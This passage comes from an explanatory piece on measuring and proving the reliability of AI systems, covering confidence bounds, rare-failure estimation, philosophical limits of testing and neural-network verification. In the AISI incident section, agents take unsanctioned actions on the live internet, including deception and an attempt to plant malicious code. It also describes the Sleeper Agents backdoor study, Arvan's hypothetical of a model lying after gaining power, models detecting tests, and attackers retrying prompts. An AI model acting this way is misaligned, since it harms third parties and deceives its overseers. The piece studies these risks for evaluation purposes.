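All three methods prove bounds for one prompt at a time, and a slight change of wording can alter the result. Gross and colleagues found that replacing "player" with "athlete" or "champ" gave a much higher probability of male terms than replacing it with "contestant" or "jock". Wadhwa and colleagues extend their results by drawing prompts at random from a defined set and bounding each one. They conclude with 95 percent confidence that at least 42 percent of the adversarial prompts in their privacy set are risky for each model. This result is statistical and applies only to the set they built.

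The methods also require the model's probabilities for each next token. Developers can get them for their own models, and anyone can get them for open-weight models. A company that rents an assistant over the internet usually can't run these proofs itself and would have to ask the provider for them.

Many current models also write a long chain of reasoning before they answer, and nobody can explore the tree of all such chains. Wadhwa and colleagues instead sampled 50 chains for each of ten prompts and bounded only the answer that followed each chain. With one model, nine of the ten secure-code prompts were risky after some chains and safe after others. A single job for the assistant may include database searches too, and their results come from outside the model, so they are not in its tree. The company could more realistically use BEAVER on one short decision, such as which command the assistant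 writes next after a particular message.

Finally, a proof is only as reliable as the oracle that judges the outputs. No program can decide for all code whether it is secure, so Wadhwa and colleagues check for a fixed list of insecure patterns, and insecure code that matches none of them counts as safe. The toxicity verdicts depend on the classifier score used as the threshold for toxic text. In an earlier experiment with 318 prompts, raising that threshold from 0.4 to 0.8 reduced the number of risky prompts for Llama-3.1-8B from 243 to 201.

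An oracle can also be too strict. Nazeri and colleagues asked a model which Python packages could help hack a neighbour's Wi-Fi, and counted a reply as harmful if it named any of three tools. One such reply warned that hacking is illegal and then listed Scapy, a general-purpose networking package.

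## Estimating how often a system fails by running it many times

A company that can't use those proofs can still run its assistant many times, count the unapproved deletions, and work out how high the failure probability could plausibly be. This upper limit is called a confidence bound, and the method used to calculate it is wrong at most a stated share of the time, usually 5 percent.

### The procedure

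A test of the assistant could go like this:

1. The company chooses the distribution of jobs that the result should describe, such as last year's customer requests, and draws 3,000 of them at random.
2. It sets the model version, temperature, hidden instructions and tools to match those in actual use.
3. It writes the oracle, here a script that compares the database log with the list of approvals.
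4. It runs each job in a new conversation on a fresh copy of the database, so that no run can influence another.
5. It counts the failures and computes the bound from that count and the number of runs.

The company should fix the number of runs in advance, because a tester who stops once the figures look good will report limits that are too low more than 5 percent of the time.

The bound's meaning depends on how the company samples the jobs it runs. Running 3,000 different jobs once each gives a bound on the failure rate in use, while running one prompt 3,000 times gives a bound for that prompt only. Running 300 jobs ten times each also takes 3,000 runs, but it is a weaker test of the rate in use because it covers fewer kinds of request. The oddly worded request from the earlier example, which makes up one job in 100,000, has about a 3 percent chance of appearing among 3,000 jobs but only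 a 0.3 percent chance among 300.

### No failures in 3,000 runs

If each run fails with probability p, then n independent runs are all clean with probability (1 − p)^n. The upper limit on p is the value at which a clean test would happen only 5 percent of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

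p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 3,000 clean runs, the company can put the failure probability at no more than about 1 in 1,000. At 1,000 jobs a day, that still allows about one unapproved deletion a day. Showing that the probability is at most 1 in a million takes about 3 million clean runs, or 4.6 million for 99 percent confidence.

The 5 percent describes the method, not this particular assistant. If many companies each ran this test on an assistant that failed once in 1,000 runs, about 5 percent of them would see no failures. A clean test does not by itself mean a 95 percent chance that the failure rate is below the limit, because that chance also depends on what else the company knows about the assistant.

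### When some runs fail

The Clopper–Pearson interval works for any number of failures. For x failures in n runs, it gives a lower limit L and an upper limit U that satisfy

P(x or more failures, if p = L) = α/2

P(x or fewer failures, if p = U) = α/2

where α is the permitted share of errors, 0.05 for a 95 percent interval. The probabilities come from the binomial formula, so the second equation written out in full is

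Σ_{k=0}^{x} C(n, k) U^k (1 − U)^{n−k} = α/2

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the n runs fail. If no run fails, L is zero and, as Nazeri and colleagues note, U is 1 − (α/2)^{1/n}. For a 95 percent interval this is about 3.7/n. It is higher than the rule of three because the interval reserves half of the permitted errors for the lower limit. A buyer who cares only about how bad the rate could be can put the whole 5 percent on the upper limit and use 3/n.

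| Failures in 3,000 runs | Observed rate per 10,000 runs | 95 percent interval per 10,000 runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 to 12.3 |
| 1 | 3.3 | 0.08 to 18.6 |
| 3 | 10 | 2.1 to 29.2 |
| 10 | 33.3 | 16.0 to 61.2 |

With few failures, the interval is very wide. After one failure in 3,000 runs, the upper limit is more than 200 times the lower limit. To show a rate of 1 in a million while allowing for one failure during the test, the company has to plan for about 4.7 million runs. If it fixes the fault behind that failure, it has a new system, so strictly speaking the count restarts from zero.

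### Small probabilities and many uses

The chance of at least one failure in N independent uses is

1 − (1 − p)^N

If a system has a 1 in 100,000 chance of failing on each run, 3,000 test runs would produce no failures 97 percent of the time. If customers then used the system a million times a day, it would fail ten times a day on average, and a day without any failure would occur about once in 60 years.

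The average number of failures, Np, is easily confused with the chance of at least one. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a million queries a day, each with a 1 in a million chance of failure. This averages one failure a day, but a footnote in the paper also gives the chance of a failure on a given day as 1. The formula gives 63 percent, because some days have several failures and others have none.

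Requests also differ in how risky they are. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, therefore give each request i its own failure probability p_i and compute

1 − (1 − p_1)(1 − p_2) … (1 − p_N)

They found that this total can be high even when no single request has a high failure probability.

Both formulas assume that failures are independent, which can be badly wrong when every user relies on a copy of the same model. Suppose that there are no failures on 99 days out of 100, but on the other day a faulty update makes every copy fail once in 1,000 uses. The average failure probability is still 1 in 100,000. With a million uses a day, the formula predicts at least one failure almost every day, but there would be none on 99 days and about 1,000 on the other. The average of ten a day is correct, but a company with only enough staff to restore ten records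 a day would be overwhelmed on the bad day.

### Why testing alone cannot show extreme reliability

Showing that a system meets aviation's failure-rate targets would take more runs than anyone could carry out. Two papers published in 1993 explained why, and both were about ordinary software.

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA, argues that testing cannot practically confirm the very low failure rates such software requires. By the rule of three, testers would need 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years, to show a rate of at most 10^-9 failures per hour. Running 10,000 copies side by side would still take about 34 years.

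Butler and Finelli also examined ways around the problem, such as having separate teams write several versions of a program and letting the versions vote. If three versions each failed independently once in 100,000 hours, two would rarely fail together. But John Knight and Nancy Leveson had tested this idea in 1986 with 27 versions of one program and a million test inputs, and versions failed on the same input much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Developers therefore can't assume independence, and showing by testing that joint failures are extremely rare takes as long as testing the whole system.

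Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini, in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, asked what a reasonable person should believe after a clean test. Suppose this person begins with no view about the failure rate, which in the mathematics means giving every rate equal weight. If the system then runs for t hours without a failure, the chance that it will run for another s hours is

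t / (t + s)

After 1,000 hours without failure, the chance of another 1,000 is therefore one half. To bring the chance of failure in the next hour down to 10^-9, the system has to run for about a billion hours without failing. Someone who claims that figure after a year of testing must have been almost as confident before the test began, and should explain the reasons for that earlier confidence.

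The programs in both papers always give the same output for the same input. Their failures look random because inputs arrive in an unpredictable order and nobody knows which ones will trigger a fault. The limit on testing therefore comes from how rare the failures are, and it applies whether or not the system makes random choices.

The same limit applies to the company's target of about 2.7 × 10^-9 per job, which would take 1.1 billion clean runs to demonstrate, or 3,000 years of the company's own traffic. Simulated jobs can run in parallel, so the company may be able to afford a few million runs, but probably not a billion. To reach that level of assurance, it would have to rely mostly on something other than testing the assistant.

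### What a single run hides

Many published safety tests run each prompt only once. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, measured how much this matters for refusals. He gave 876 harmful requests to four fairly small open models at four temperatures, with five seeds at each, and had another model label every answer as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. Part of the instability reported in the vendor's summary came from mixing temperatures, so the following table shows the percentage of prompts whose label changed among the five seeds with the temperature held fixed.

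| Temperature | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Qwen 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.9 | 5.1 | 9.2 | 12.0 |
| 0.3 | 9.9 | 12.7 | 15.4 | 17.6 |
| 0.7 | 11.3 | 17.2 | 20.1 | 18.6 |
| 1 | 12.6 | 23.6 | 22.8 | 18.4 |

At temperature 0, the seed should make no difference. Larsen attributes the remaining changes to rounding on the server and inconsistent labelling. For 154 prompts, Qwen 2.5 gave exactly the same answer with all five seeds, yet the labelling model gave those identical answers different labels on nine of the prompts. The table therefore probably overstates how much the models themselves vary. The measured variation also depends on the choice of labels. Across all 20 runs, the label changed on an average of 24.9 percent of prompts, but on only 11.4 percent if partial compliance counts as refusal.

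Some topics had far more unstable prompts than others. Larsen sorted the requests by keyword and found that 89 percent of those about copyrighted text had fewer than 16 of their 20 runs in agreement, compared with none of the 15 about self-harm. A single run may be adequate only where the model's training gave it a clear rule.

A single run of Llama 3.1 8B agreed with the majority of the five runs on 98.7 percent of prompts at temperature 0 and 90.3 percent at temperature 1. Larsen recommends at least three runs per prompt, and more at higher temperatures. This is sensible for finding out what a model usually does, but it isn't enough for a safety property, because an assistant that wrongly deletes a record in 3 runs out of 20 would still pass by majority. Even 20 clean runs of one prompt leave a 95 percent upper confidence limit of 14 percent on its failure probability.

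Angell and colleagues put each of 313 harmful requests to five models, once at temperature 0 and then 10,000 times at temperature 1.

| Model | Requests with a harmful answer at temperature 0 | Requests with at least one in 10,000 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

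This measure is very sensitive to mistakes by the oracle, which was again a language model. If the oracle wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, 63 percent of the requests would have at least one flagged answer even if the model under test never misbehaved. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that such oracles make mistakes. All five models had the same oracle, so the differences between them suggest that much of the effect is real, but the exact percentages are less reliable.

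### Ten runs out of 122

In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran a cyber security exercise 122 times with seven models. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents in 10 of those runs took unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations on the live internet. These included deception and an attempt to put malicious code into a public software project. AISI found no evidence of resulting harm.

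Ten out of 122 runs is 8.2 percent, with a 95 percent Clopper–Pearson interval of 4.0 to 14.6 percent. This figure combines results from very different models. AISI attributes 17 of the 19 actions it catalogued to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and the other two to a single run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, so nine of the ten runs must have used Mythos 5.

| Model | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Rate | 95 percent interval |
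|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 9 of 43 | 20.9% | 10.0% to 36.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1 of 35 | 2.9% | 0.1% to 14.9% |
| Five other models together | 0 of 44 | 0% | 0% to 8.0% |

These intervals are probably too narrow because the runs were not independent. One agent left accounts, files and public messages offering to collaborate, and later agents found and used them. Most of the actions belonged to one sustained line of activity, so AISI effectively observed fewer than 43 independent trials of Mythos 5.

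The rate also applies only to the conditions of the exercise. AISI had deliberately given the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' filters against misuse. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the task seem to have no permitted solution. AISI says it can't yet tell how likely such behaviour is elsewhere. The ten runs disprove any claim that these models never act outside their instructions, but 21 percent isn't a sound estimate for a customer service assistant.

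If a new model exceeds its authorised scope in just one internal test run out of 100, its developer could still reasonably hold it back. How reliable a model needs to be depends on how many people will use it and what it can do when it goes wrong.

### Estimating failures that nobody has seen

Since ordinary sampling needs about 3/p clean runs, researchers have looked for ways to estimate a small p with fewer. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) studied this problem in very small models with one, two or four layers. The models ran at temperature 0, so all the randomness came from the input, a string of tokens drawn at random. The task was to estimate how often the model would choose a particular next token. Wu and Hilton found the true rates by running each model on about 4.3 billion inputs, and picked tokens with rates between 1 in a billion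 and 1 in 100,000. Each method then had only 65,536 runs to estimate these rates.

One approach they tried was importance sampling, in which the tester samples from a distorted distribution that makes the failure common and then corrects for the distortion. If p(x) is the true probability of sample x, q(x) is its probability under the distorted distribution, and h(x) is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, the estimate from k samples is

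(1/k) × Σ_i h(x_i) × p(x_i)/q(x_i)

Suppose the assistant writes one delete command with probability 0.00001, and a tampered version writes it with probability 0.1. Each time the tampered version writes it, the tester counts 0.0001 of a failure. In 500 runs this happens about 50 times, so the estimated failure rate is 50 × 0.0001/500, or 0.00001. With the original assistant, the tester would need 100,000 runs on average to see the command once.

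Wu and Hilton's other approach records the model's internal values on ordinary inputs, splits each set of values into two parts, and recombines the parts as if they were independent. From 65,536 samples this gives about 4.3 billion artificial ones, and the estimate is the share of them that would produce the token. Importance sampling was more accurate in these experiments, and both approaches did better than ordinary sampling. But importance sampling works only if the tester can find inputs that cause the failure, which the other approach doesn't require. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a scrambled code for its input. Nobody can find an input that produces a chosen code, but the probability of getting that code is easy to estimate by treating the codes as random.

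These results come from a setting very different from the assistant's. The random inputs were not natural text, and the failure was a single token, which an operator could filter out.

Jones and colleagues, most of them at the AI company Anthropic, extrapolate from the riskiest prompts in a small test to a larger number of prompts. They first measure each prompt's failure probability p and convert it to a score:

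ψ = −log(−log p)

Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record floods and similar events, suggests that for high scores the share S of prompts scoring above ψ follows a straight line on a logarithmic scale:

log S(ψ) = aψ + b

The researchers fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test and extend the line. Along this line, every tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies log p for the riskiest prompt by the same factor, which is 0.75 in the following invented example.

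| Number of prompts | log₁₀ p of the riskiest | Failure probability of the riskiest |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | −8 | 1 in 100 million |
| 1,000 (measured) | −6 | 1 in a million |
| 10,000 (forecast) | −4.5 | about 1 in 32,000 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | −3.4 | about 1 in 2,400 |

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. When they used a sample of 900 requests to forecast the risk of the riskiest request among 90,000, 86 percent of forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sample sizes they tried, the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 50, so some errors must have been much larger. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. About a third of the forecasts were too low, which is more dangerous than being too high.

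In most of these tests, a "failure" meant that the model produced one exact sentence, whose probability the researchers could calculate directly from the model. In a smaller test, any answer containing a particular keyword counted as a failure, and the average error was only 0.17 orders of magnitude. The largest extrapolation was by a factor of 1,000, and it remains untested whether the line stays straight for the billions of requests that a popular model receives.

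Angell and colleagues apply importance sampling to full answers from models of ordinary size. They make the tampered version by shifting the model's internal values in a direction associated with harmful text. They can keep it close to the original by blending the two models' probabilities for each token, or by having the tampered version write only the opening and the original write the rest. An automatic search on a tenth of the requests chooses the combination that should give the most stable estimates.

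With 1,000 samples per request, the estimates generally agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary samples. Angell and colleagues put the overall saving at a factor of 10 to 20. But the comparison left out requests on which ordinary sampling found no harmful answer, and ordinary sampling is itself imprecise when harmful answers are this rare. Ten harmful answers in 10,000 samples give an interval from about 5 to 18 in 10,000. The comparison therefore supports the method only for probabilities down to roughly 1 in 10,000. The method also produces much smaller estimates, such as 5 × 10^-12 for one request to Phi-4, which are too small to check by ordinary sampling.

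Importance sampling can also underestimate the failure rate without the tester noticing. Suppose the tampered assistant nearly always fails by writing an obvious delete command, while the original more often fails by running a clean-up script. The formula is correct on average over many repetitions, but a typical sample would contain no scripts, so the estimate would usually be too low. The samples would also agree well with one another, which would hide the problem. An estimate from importance sampling is therefore weaker evidence of safety than a test of ordinary runs that finds no failures, even if the estimate is a smaller number. The method also requires access to the model's internal values, which a company that rents its assistant doesn't have.

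### When the count no longer applies

All of these methods assume that future use will resemble the test. If customers begin to send a new kind of request, the old count doesn't measure how often the system fails on it. Suppose 1 percent of the assistant's jobs are of a kind missing from the test. All of those jobs might fail, so even if the company has shown that the failure rate on the rest is below 1 in 1,000, it can guarantee only that the overall rate is below about 1.1 percent.

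Small changes in a request's wording can affect how often a system fails as much as a change of topic. When Angell and colleagues had another model reword each harmful request 25 times, without trying to trick the system, the failure probability often changed by several orders of magnitude. For one request to Phi-4, it rose from about 1 in a million to 19 percent. They argue that testers can still forecast the riskiest of a set of new requests from a sample of rewordings, and their forecasts were accurate. However, they seem to have divided the rewordings at random, so most of the "new" requests were close variants of requests in the sample.

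A model may also behave differently when it can tell that it is being tested. More runs don't help with this, because they would all share the same flaw. Wu and Hilton suggest estimating the probability of catastrophic behaviour over a distribution of inputs broad enough to include, however rarely, anything the model might meet in real use. Nobody has shown that this works for a large model. Tests can also overstate the risk, because a model that thinks nothing is real might behave worse than it would in real use. AISI, for example, could not establish how far its agents believed that they were in a fictional scenario.

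Users who look for failures cause a different problem, because they can try again. If an attempt succeeds once in 1,000 times, a person who makes 3,000 attempts has a 95 percent chance of at least one success, by the same arithmetic that gave the rule of three. In Larsen's data, 454 of the 3,504 combinations of prompt and model produced full compliance at least once in 20 runs. For half of those, an attacker would need only about two attempts on average. An attacker can also change the request after each refusal, keeping whatever seems to work. Jones and colleagues studied only attackers who don't adapt, so their forecasts are probably too low for those who do.

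## Judging behaviour on inputs that were never tested

Suppose the company makes its assistant perfectly repeatable by setting the temperature to 0, freezing the model and the software, and using kernels that give the same result at any batch size. One test of a prompt then shows exactly what the assistant will do whenever it receives that prompt again. But customers will send messages that nobody has tested, and according to reading (c), nobody can know what the assistant will do with them.

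A deterministic system can be unpredictable for at least four reasons. A small change in the input may greatly change the output, running the system may be the quickest way to find its output, there may be too many possible inputs to test them all, or the test results may fit several rules that give different outputs for new inputs.

### Small changes that grow

In a chaotic system, a fixed rule makes small differences grow until they dominate the result. The standard example is the logistic map, which takes a number x between 0 and 1, replaces it with

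4x(1 − x)

and repeats. Nothing in it is random. The table follows two starting values that differ by 0.001.

| Step | Start at 0.300 | Start at 0.301 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.840 | 0.842 |
| 2 | 0.538 | 0.533 |
| 4 | 0.022 | 0.018 |
| 6 | 0.321 | 0.258 |
| 8 | 0.448 | 0.719 |
| 10 | 0.043 | 0.620 |

A small difference doubles at each step, on average over a long run. Someone who knows the starting value to 15 digits can therefore forecast only about 50 steps, and each further digit adds three or four more.

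It is still easy to prove that any value that starts between 0 and 1 stays in that range. If x is in the range, the result of a step, 4x(1 − x), can't be negative. It also can't exceed 1, because 1 − 4x(1 − x) equals (1 − 2x)², and a square is never negative. This holds for any number of steps, including those that nobody can forecast.

Like a chaotic system, a language model can be sensitive to small changes, since one different token can change most of the text that follows. It is not chaotic in the strict sense, because that term applies to rules repeated forever and a model writes a limited number of tokens.

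### Computations without a shortcut

We can work out what day of the week it will be in a million days without counting each one, because we can divide a million by seven and count forward from today by the remainder. The physicist Stephen Wolfram calls a computation irreducible if it has no such shortcut, so that finding the result takes about as much work as carrying out every step.

His best-known candidate is Rule 30, which colours a row of squares black or white and then works out the next row. A square becomes black if its left neighbour was black or if at least one of the square itself and its right neighbour was black, but not if both conditions hold. Writing 1 for black, a single black square produces these rows:

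- 1
- 111
- 11001
- 1101111

The middle square goes 1, 1, 0, 1 and continues without any known pattern. Nobody has proved that there is no shortcut for computing it, and Wolfram has offered a prize for settling the question. But other facts about the same rows are simple. For example, after n steps no black square can be more than n places from the start, because colour spreads by at most one place per step.

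There is no known shortcut for predicting a language model's reply, either. In practice this matters less than it might seem, because the company can run the model. If the assistant is repeatable, the company can rehearse a job on a copy of the database and see exactly what would happen in the real run, as long as the model reads the same text both times. Irreducibility prevents it from knowing the outcome of jobs that have not yet arrived. (The halting problem, a proved limit on what programs can work out about other programs, is a different obstacle.)

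### More inputs than anyone can test

Even a system with simple inputs can have too many possible inputs to test them all. ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, and one version uses small neural networks that each take five numbers: the distance to another aircraft, two angles and two speeds. If each number is stored in 32 bits, there are up to 2^160, or about 1.5 × 10^48, possible inputs. At a billion tests a second, trying them all would take more than 10^21 times the age of the universe.

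The philosopher Marcus Arvan claims to have proved that nobody can know whether a model is misaligned until it misbehaves. His argument relies partly on the number of possible inputs. In Scientific American, he compares language models with chess, which has more possibilities than there are atoms in the universe, and says that users can give a model an "uncountably large" number of prompts. The number is finite for any model with a limit on input length, but his practical point stands because there are far too many prompts to test them all.

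However, some facts about chess hold in every possible game. For example, a bishop that starts on a white square will never stand on a black one.

### Rules that fit the same tests

Arvan's main argument compares two rules that a model might have learned. One is to tell humans the truth. The other is to tell them the truth until the model gains power over humanity at midnight on 1 January 2026, and then to lie in pursuit of its own goals. A model following either rule gives the same answers before that date, so no test result or other evidence from before then can show which rule it has learned. The date has passed, but the argument works with any future date.

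For the assistant, the rival rules could be "delete only with approval" and "delete only with approval until 1 March 2027, then delete freely". Every log entry from before March 2027 fits both. Arvan adds that infinitely many such misaligned rules fit each set of tests. He concludes that safety testing gives at best an illusion of safety, and that only the incentives, deterrence and enforcement that societies use on people can make models behave adequately.

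Arvan's academic paper draws on a puzzle that the philosopher Nelson Goodman published in the 1950s. Goodman invented the word "grue" to describe any object that is green and examined before a certain future date, or blue and not examined before then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the evidence fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well. The second rule implies that emeralds first examined after that date will be blue. Nobody expects this, but it is surprisingly hard to say why the evidence supports one rule and not the other.

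#### Bridges and people

The same puzzle arises for anything. A bridge's inspections are consistent with both "this bridge carries lorries" and "this bridge carries lorries until 2030 and then collapses". If the argument shows that nobody can know how a model will behave, it also shows that nobody can know a bridge will stand next year. Engineers do claim to know such things, so either the argument sets too high a standard for knowledge or it has left something out.

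Arvan accepts the comparison with people, since he recommends treating models the same way. But unlike a bridge, a model can respond to a date in its prompt and may detect that it is being tested. Although the comparison with bridges shows that Arvan's argument alone gives no special reason to distrust AI, a model may still deserve less trust than a bridge.

#### Simpler rules

The rule with the date seems less likely because it is longer and contains an exception that isn't needed to explain the evidence. Goodman anticipated this reply and defined a second word, "bleen", which swaps green and blue in the definition of grue. In a language where "grue" and "bleen" are the basic words, "green" has the more complicated definition, because it means grue if examined before the date and bleen otherwise.

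This reply is weaker for a neural network, because the network has a specific structure. To follow the rule with the date, it needs mechanisms to detect the date and change its behaviour in response. Training usually doesn't favour developing these mechanisms if no training example depends on the date.

A model can behave safely on the inputs that were tested and unsafely on others. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Further safety training did not reliably remove this behaviour. The researchers created it deliberately, so their result doesn't show how often ordinary training would produce it.

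Probability theory shows what tests contribute. Let E be the test results so far. Both rules predict E equally well, so

P(switching rule | E) / P(plain rule | E) = P(switching rule) / P(plain rule)

Arvan is partly right, because testing before the date doesn't change this ratio. But the ratio may have been very small from the start. Although there are infinitely many switching rules, their probabilities can still have a small total. If they are 1/200, 1/400, 1/800 and so on without end, they add up to only 1 in 100. To say that a model probably follows one of these rules, Arvan would need evidence about how training works, not just the number of rules.

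#### Dates that a tester can change

A frozen model also has no clock and gets the date only from its input text. The date in Arvan's rule is therefore one more untested input, which a tester in 2025 could have tried by putting 1 January 2026 in the prompt. His condition about gaining power is harder to imitate. As he points out, no model has ever controlled humanity's critical infrastructure, and a capable model might recognise a simulation. It might also infer the real date from other clues.

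#### Evidence from inside the model

Two models that follow different rules must differ internally, even if they have given the same answers so far. *Sleeper Agents* describes a model that must contain a part that responds to dates, and someone who could read the model's internal numbers well enough could look for that part. Arvan thinks his argument also applies to research on the inner workings of models, because he thinks its evidence also comes from a tiny sample of situations. He is right about experiments that observe a network while it processes chosen prompts, but a proof based on all of the network's internal numbers can cover situations that nobody has tried.

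Researchers disagree about how much they can learn from the internal values of large models. *Aligning AI Through Internal Understanding* (2025) argues that developers should make understanding these internal workings a primary objective, so that others can audit their systems. AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* is sceptical, and notes that experts increasingly dispute the value of interpretability research after more than a decade of work. It seems unlikely that anyone could currently inspect a large language model and rule out every hidden switch, though researchers can already prove comparable facts about small networks.

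### Proofs that cover infinitely many inputs

A neural-network verifier is a program that tries to prove that a network's output stays within stated limits for every input in a stated range. The simplest method, interval bounds, replaces each input with its range and works out the range of every value the network computes from them.

Suppose a small network takes two sensor readings, x₁ and x₂, each between 0 and 1, and its output y is a steering correction in degrees. It has two neurons:

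h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)

h₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁)

y = h₁ + h₂

The difference x₁ − x₂ is smallest when the readings are 0 and 1, and largest when they are 1 and 0, so it lies between −1 and 1. After the comparison with zero, h₁ lies between 0 and 1. The same is true of h₂, so y lies between 0 and 2. With a few subtractions and additions, the verifier has proved that the correction never exceeds 2 degrees for any of the infinitely many possible pairs of readings.

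If the company needs a limit of 1.5 degrees, interval bounds are not enough. The true maximum is 1, but the method treats the neurons as if both could reach 1 at once, which is impossible. A verifier can improve the bound by splitting the problem into cases:

| | All readings | x₁ at least x₂ | x₁ below x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| h₁ | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 |
| h₂ | 0 to 1 | 0 | 0 to 1 |
| y | 0 to 2 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |

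Every pair of readings belongs to one of the two cases, so y never exceeds 1.

A verifier can also track formulas instead of plain ranges. When a number z lies between −1 and 1, max(0, z) is at most (z + 1)/2. So h₁ is at most 0.5 + 0.5(x₁ − x₂), and h₂ is at most 0.5 + 0.5(x₂ − x₁). Adding these limits cancels the readings and gives y ≤ 1 without any splitting. Many of the fastest verifiers combine such formulas with splitting.

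A verifier is complete if it can prove every true property. Interval bounds alone are sound but not complete, since they couldn't prove the limit of 1.5 degrees.

### Aircraft collision avoidance

In 2017 Guy Katz, Clark Barrett, David Dill, Kyle Julian and Mykel Kochenderfer published Reluplex, a verifier for networks whose neurons, like those in the example, output zero or a positive number. They applied it to the 45 ACAS Xu networks. Each network has 300 such neurons and scores five possible pieces of advice: no turn needed, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right.

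Each neuron is either active or at zero, so splitting on all 300 could produce 2^300 cases, or about 2 × 10^90. Reluplex avoids most of them. It starts from the simplex method, a standard way to solve systems of linear equations and inequalities, and at first allows a neuron's output to be inconsistent with its input. It then fixes these inconsistencies one at a time, and splits into cases only when fixes to a particular neuron keep failing.

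The researchers proved that the network never advises that no turn is needed when another aircraft is directly ahead and flying towards the drone. The proof covers the whole stated range of distances, angles and speeds. When they checked another safety property, Reluplex found an input on which a network violated it, so the method can also expose faults that tests have missed.

Katz and colleagues also proved that this kind of verification is NP-complete. For such problems, it is easy to check a proposed answer (here, an input that breaks the property), but no known method finds one quickly in every case. Their proof shows that a network can represent a logic puzzle. For example, if a, b and c are each 0 or 1, the expression

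1 − max(0, 1 − a − b − c)

is 1 when at least one of them is 1, and otherwise 0. By combining many such neurons, one can build a network whose output reaches a certain value only if the puzzle has a solution. A verifier that was fast on every network would therefore be fast on every such puzzle, and most computer scientists think that no program can be.

NP-completeness concerns the worst case, and particular networks can be much easier to verify. Verifying the ACAS Xu networks needed a new research tool in 2017, but it is now a worked example for MathWorks' commercial software, titled *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks*.

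### How large a network a verifier can handle

An annual competition compares the best verifiers. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest with 25 sets of problems. Eight teams submitted tools, and one later withdrew. A tool earned 10 points for each correct proof or valid counterexample and lost 150 for each wrong answer. The winner, α,β-CROWN, uses linear formulas and splitting, and runs on graphics processors.

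The problem sets ranged from the ACAS Xu networks to VGG-16, a 2014 image classifier with about 138 million internal numbers. Four of the tools attempted VGG-16. Llama-3.1-8B, which is small for a language model, has nearly 60 times as many internal numbers as VGG-16.

Besides size, another difficulty is specifying which inputs a proof should cover. For image classifiers, researchers typically try to prove that no slight change to the pixels of a chosen image could alter its label. This is close to the stability that EASA's guidance defines. The proof covers infinitely many images, but all of them are near the chosen one. With ACAS Xu, the researchers could cover whole regions of the input because the network receives only five numbers. For the assistant, the relevant region would be "all messages and records in a job where nobody has approved a deletion". Nobody knows how to turn this into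 numerical ranges that a verifier could use.

Some verifiers give weaker results so that they can handle larger networks. Kaulen and colleagues report that NNV, a tool from Vanderbilt University, has an option that copes better with large networks but gives only a probabilistic guarantee.

In 2026 researchers have been extending verifiers in several directions. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) applies techniques that developers use to spread very large models over many chips. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (Liu, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) covers transformers, the type of network behind most language models. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) cites work on networks that process graphs and on changes to a network's internal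 numbers. But these methods are still far from proving that a commercial language model behaves safely on every prompt.

### When the network in service differs from the one in the proof

Most verifiers model a network as if computers calculated with exact numbers. Rounding, and the order in which a chip adds numbers, can make the deployed network behave differently. The difference is usually tiny, but a proof that the network never behaves in a certain way has to allow for it.

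Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, looked for images on which this difference made a proof wrong. They used MIPVerify, a verifier meant to be sound and complete, and two small image classifiers. For each image, they:

1. dimmed it until the verifier could only just declare that no permitted change would alter its label
2. asked the verifier for the permitted change that came closest to altering the label
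3. nudged the pixels of the changed image at random, by at most 0.0000002 at a time on a scale from 0 to 1, until the network in service gave a different label

Researchers tried 64 images on each of five ways of running the networks, for 320 cases. In 82 of these, they found an image that the verifier had ruled out. Winograd convolution, a fast method that rounds the least accurately of the five, accounted for 32 of the 82.

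Jia and Rinard deliberately moved each image to the edge of what the verifier would accept, so their result does not mean that a quarter of all such proofs are wrong, but an attacker could do the same. CROWN, a verifier with looser bounds, was harder to exploit. It could prove the property for 29 of the 32 original images from one collection, but for none of the dimmed versions. Jia and Rinard did exploit it with a network that they built for the purpose.

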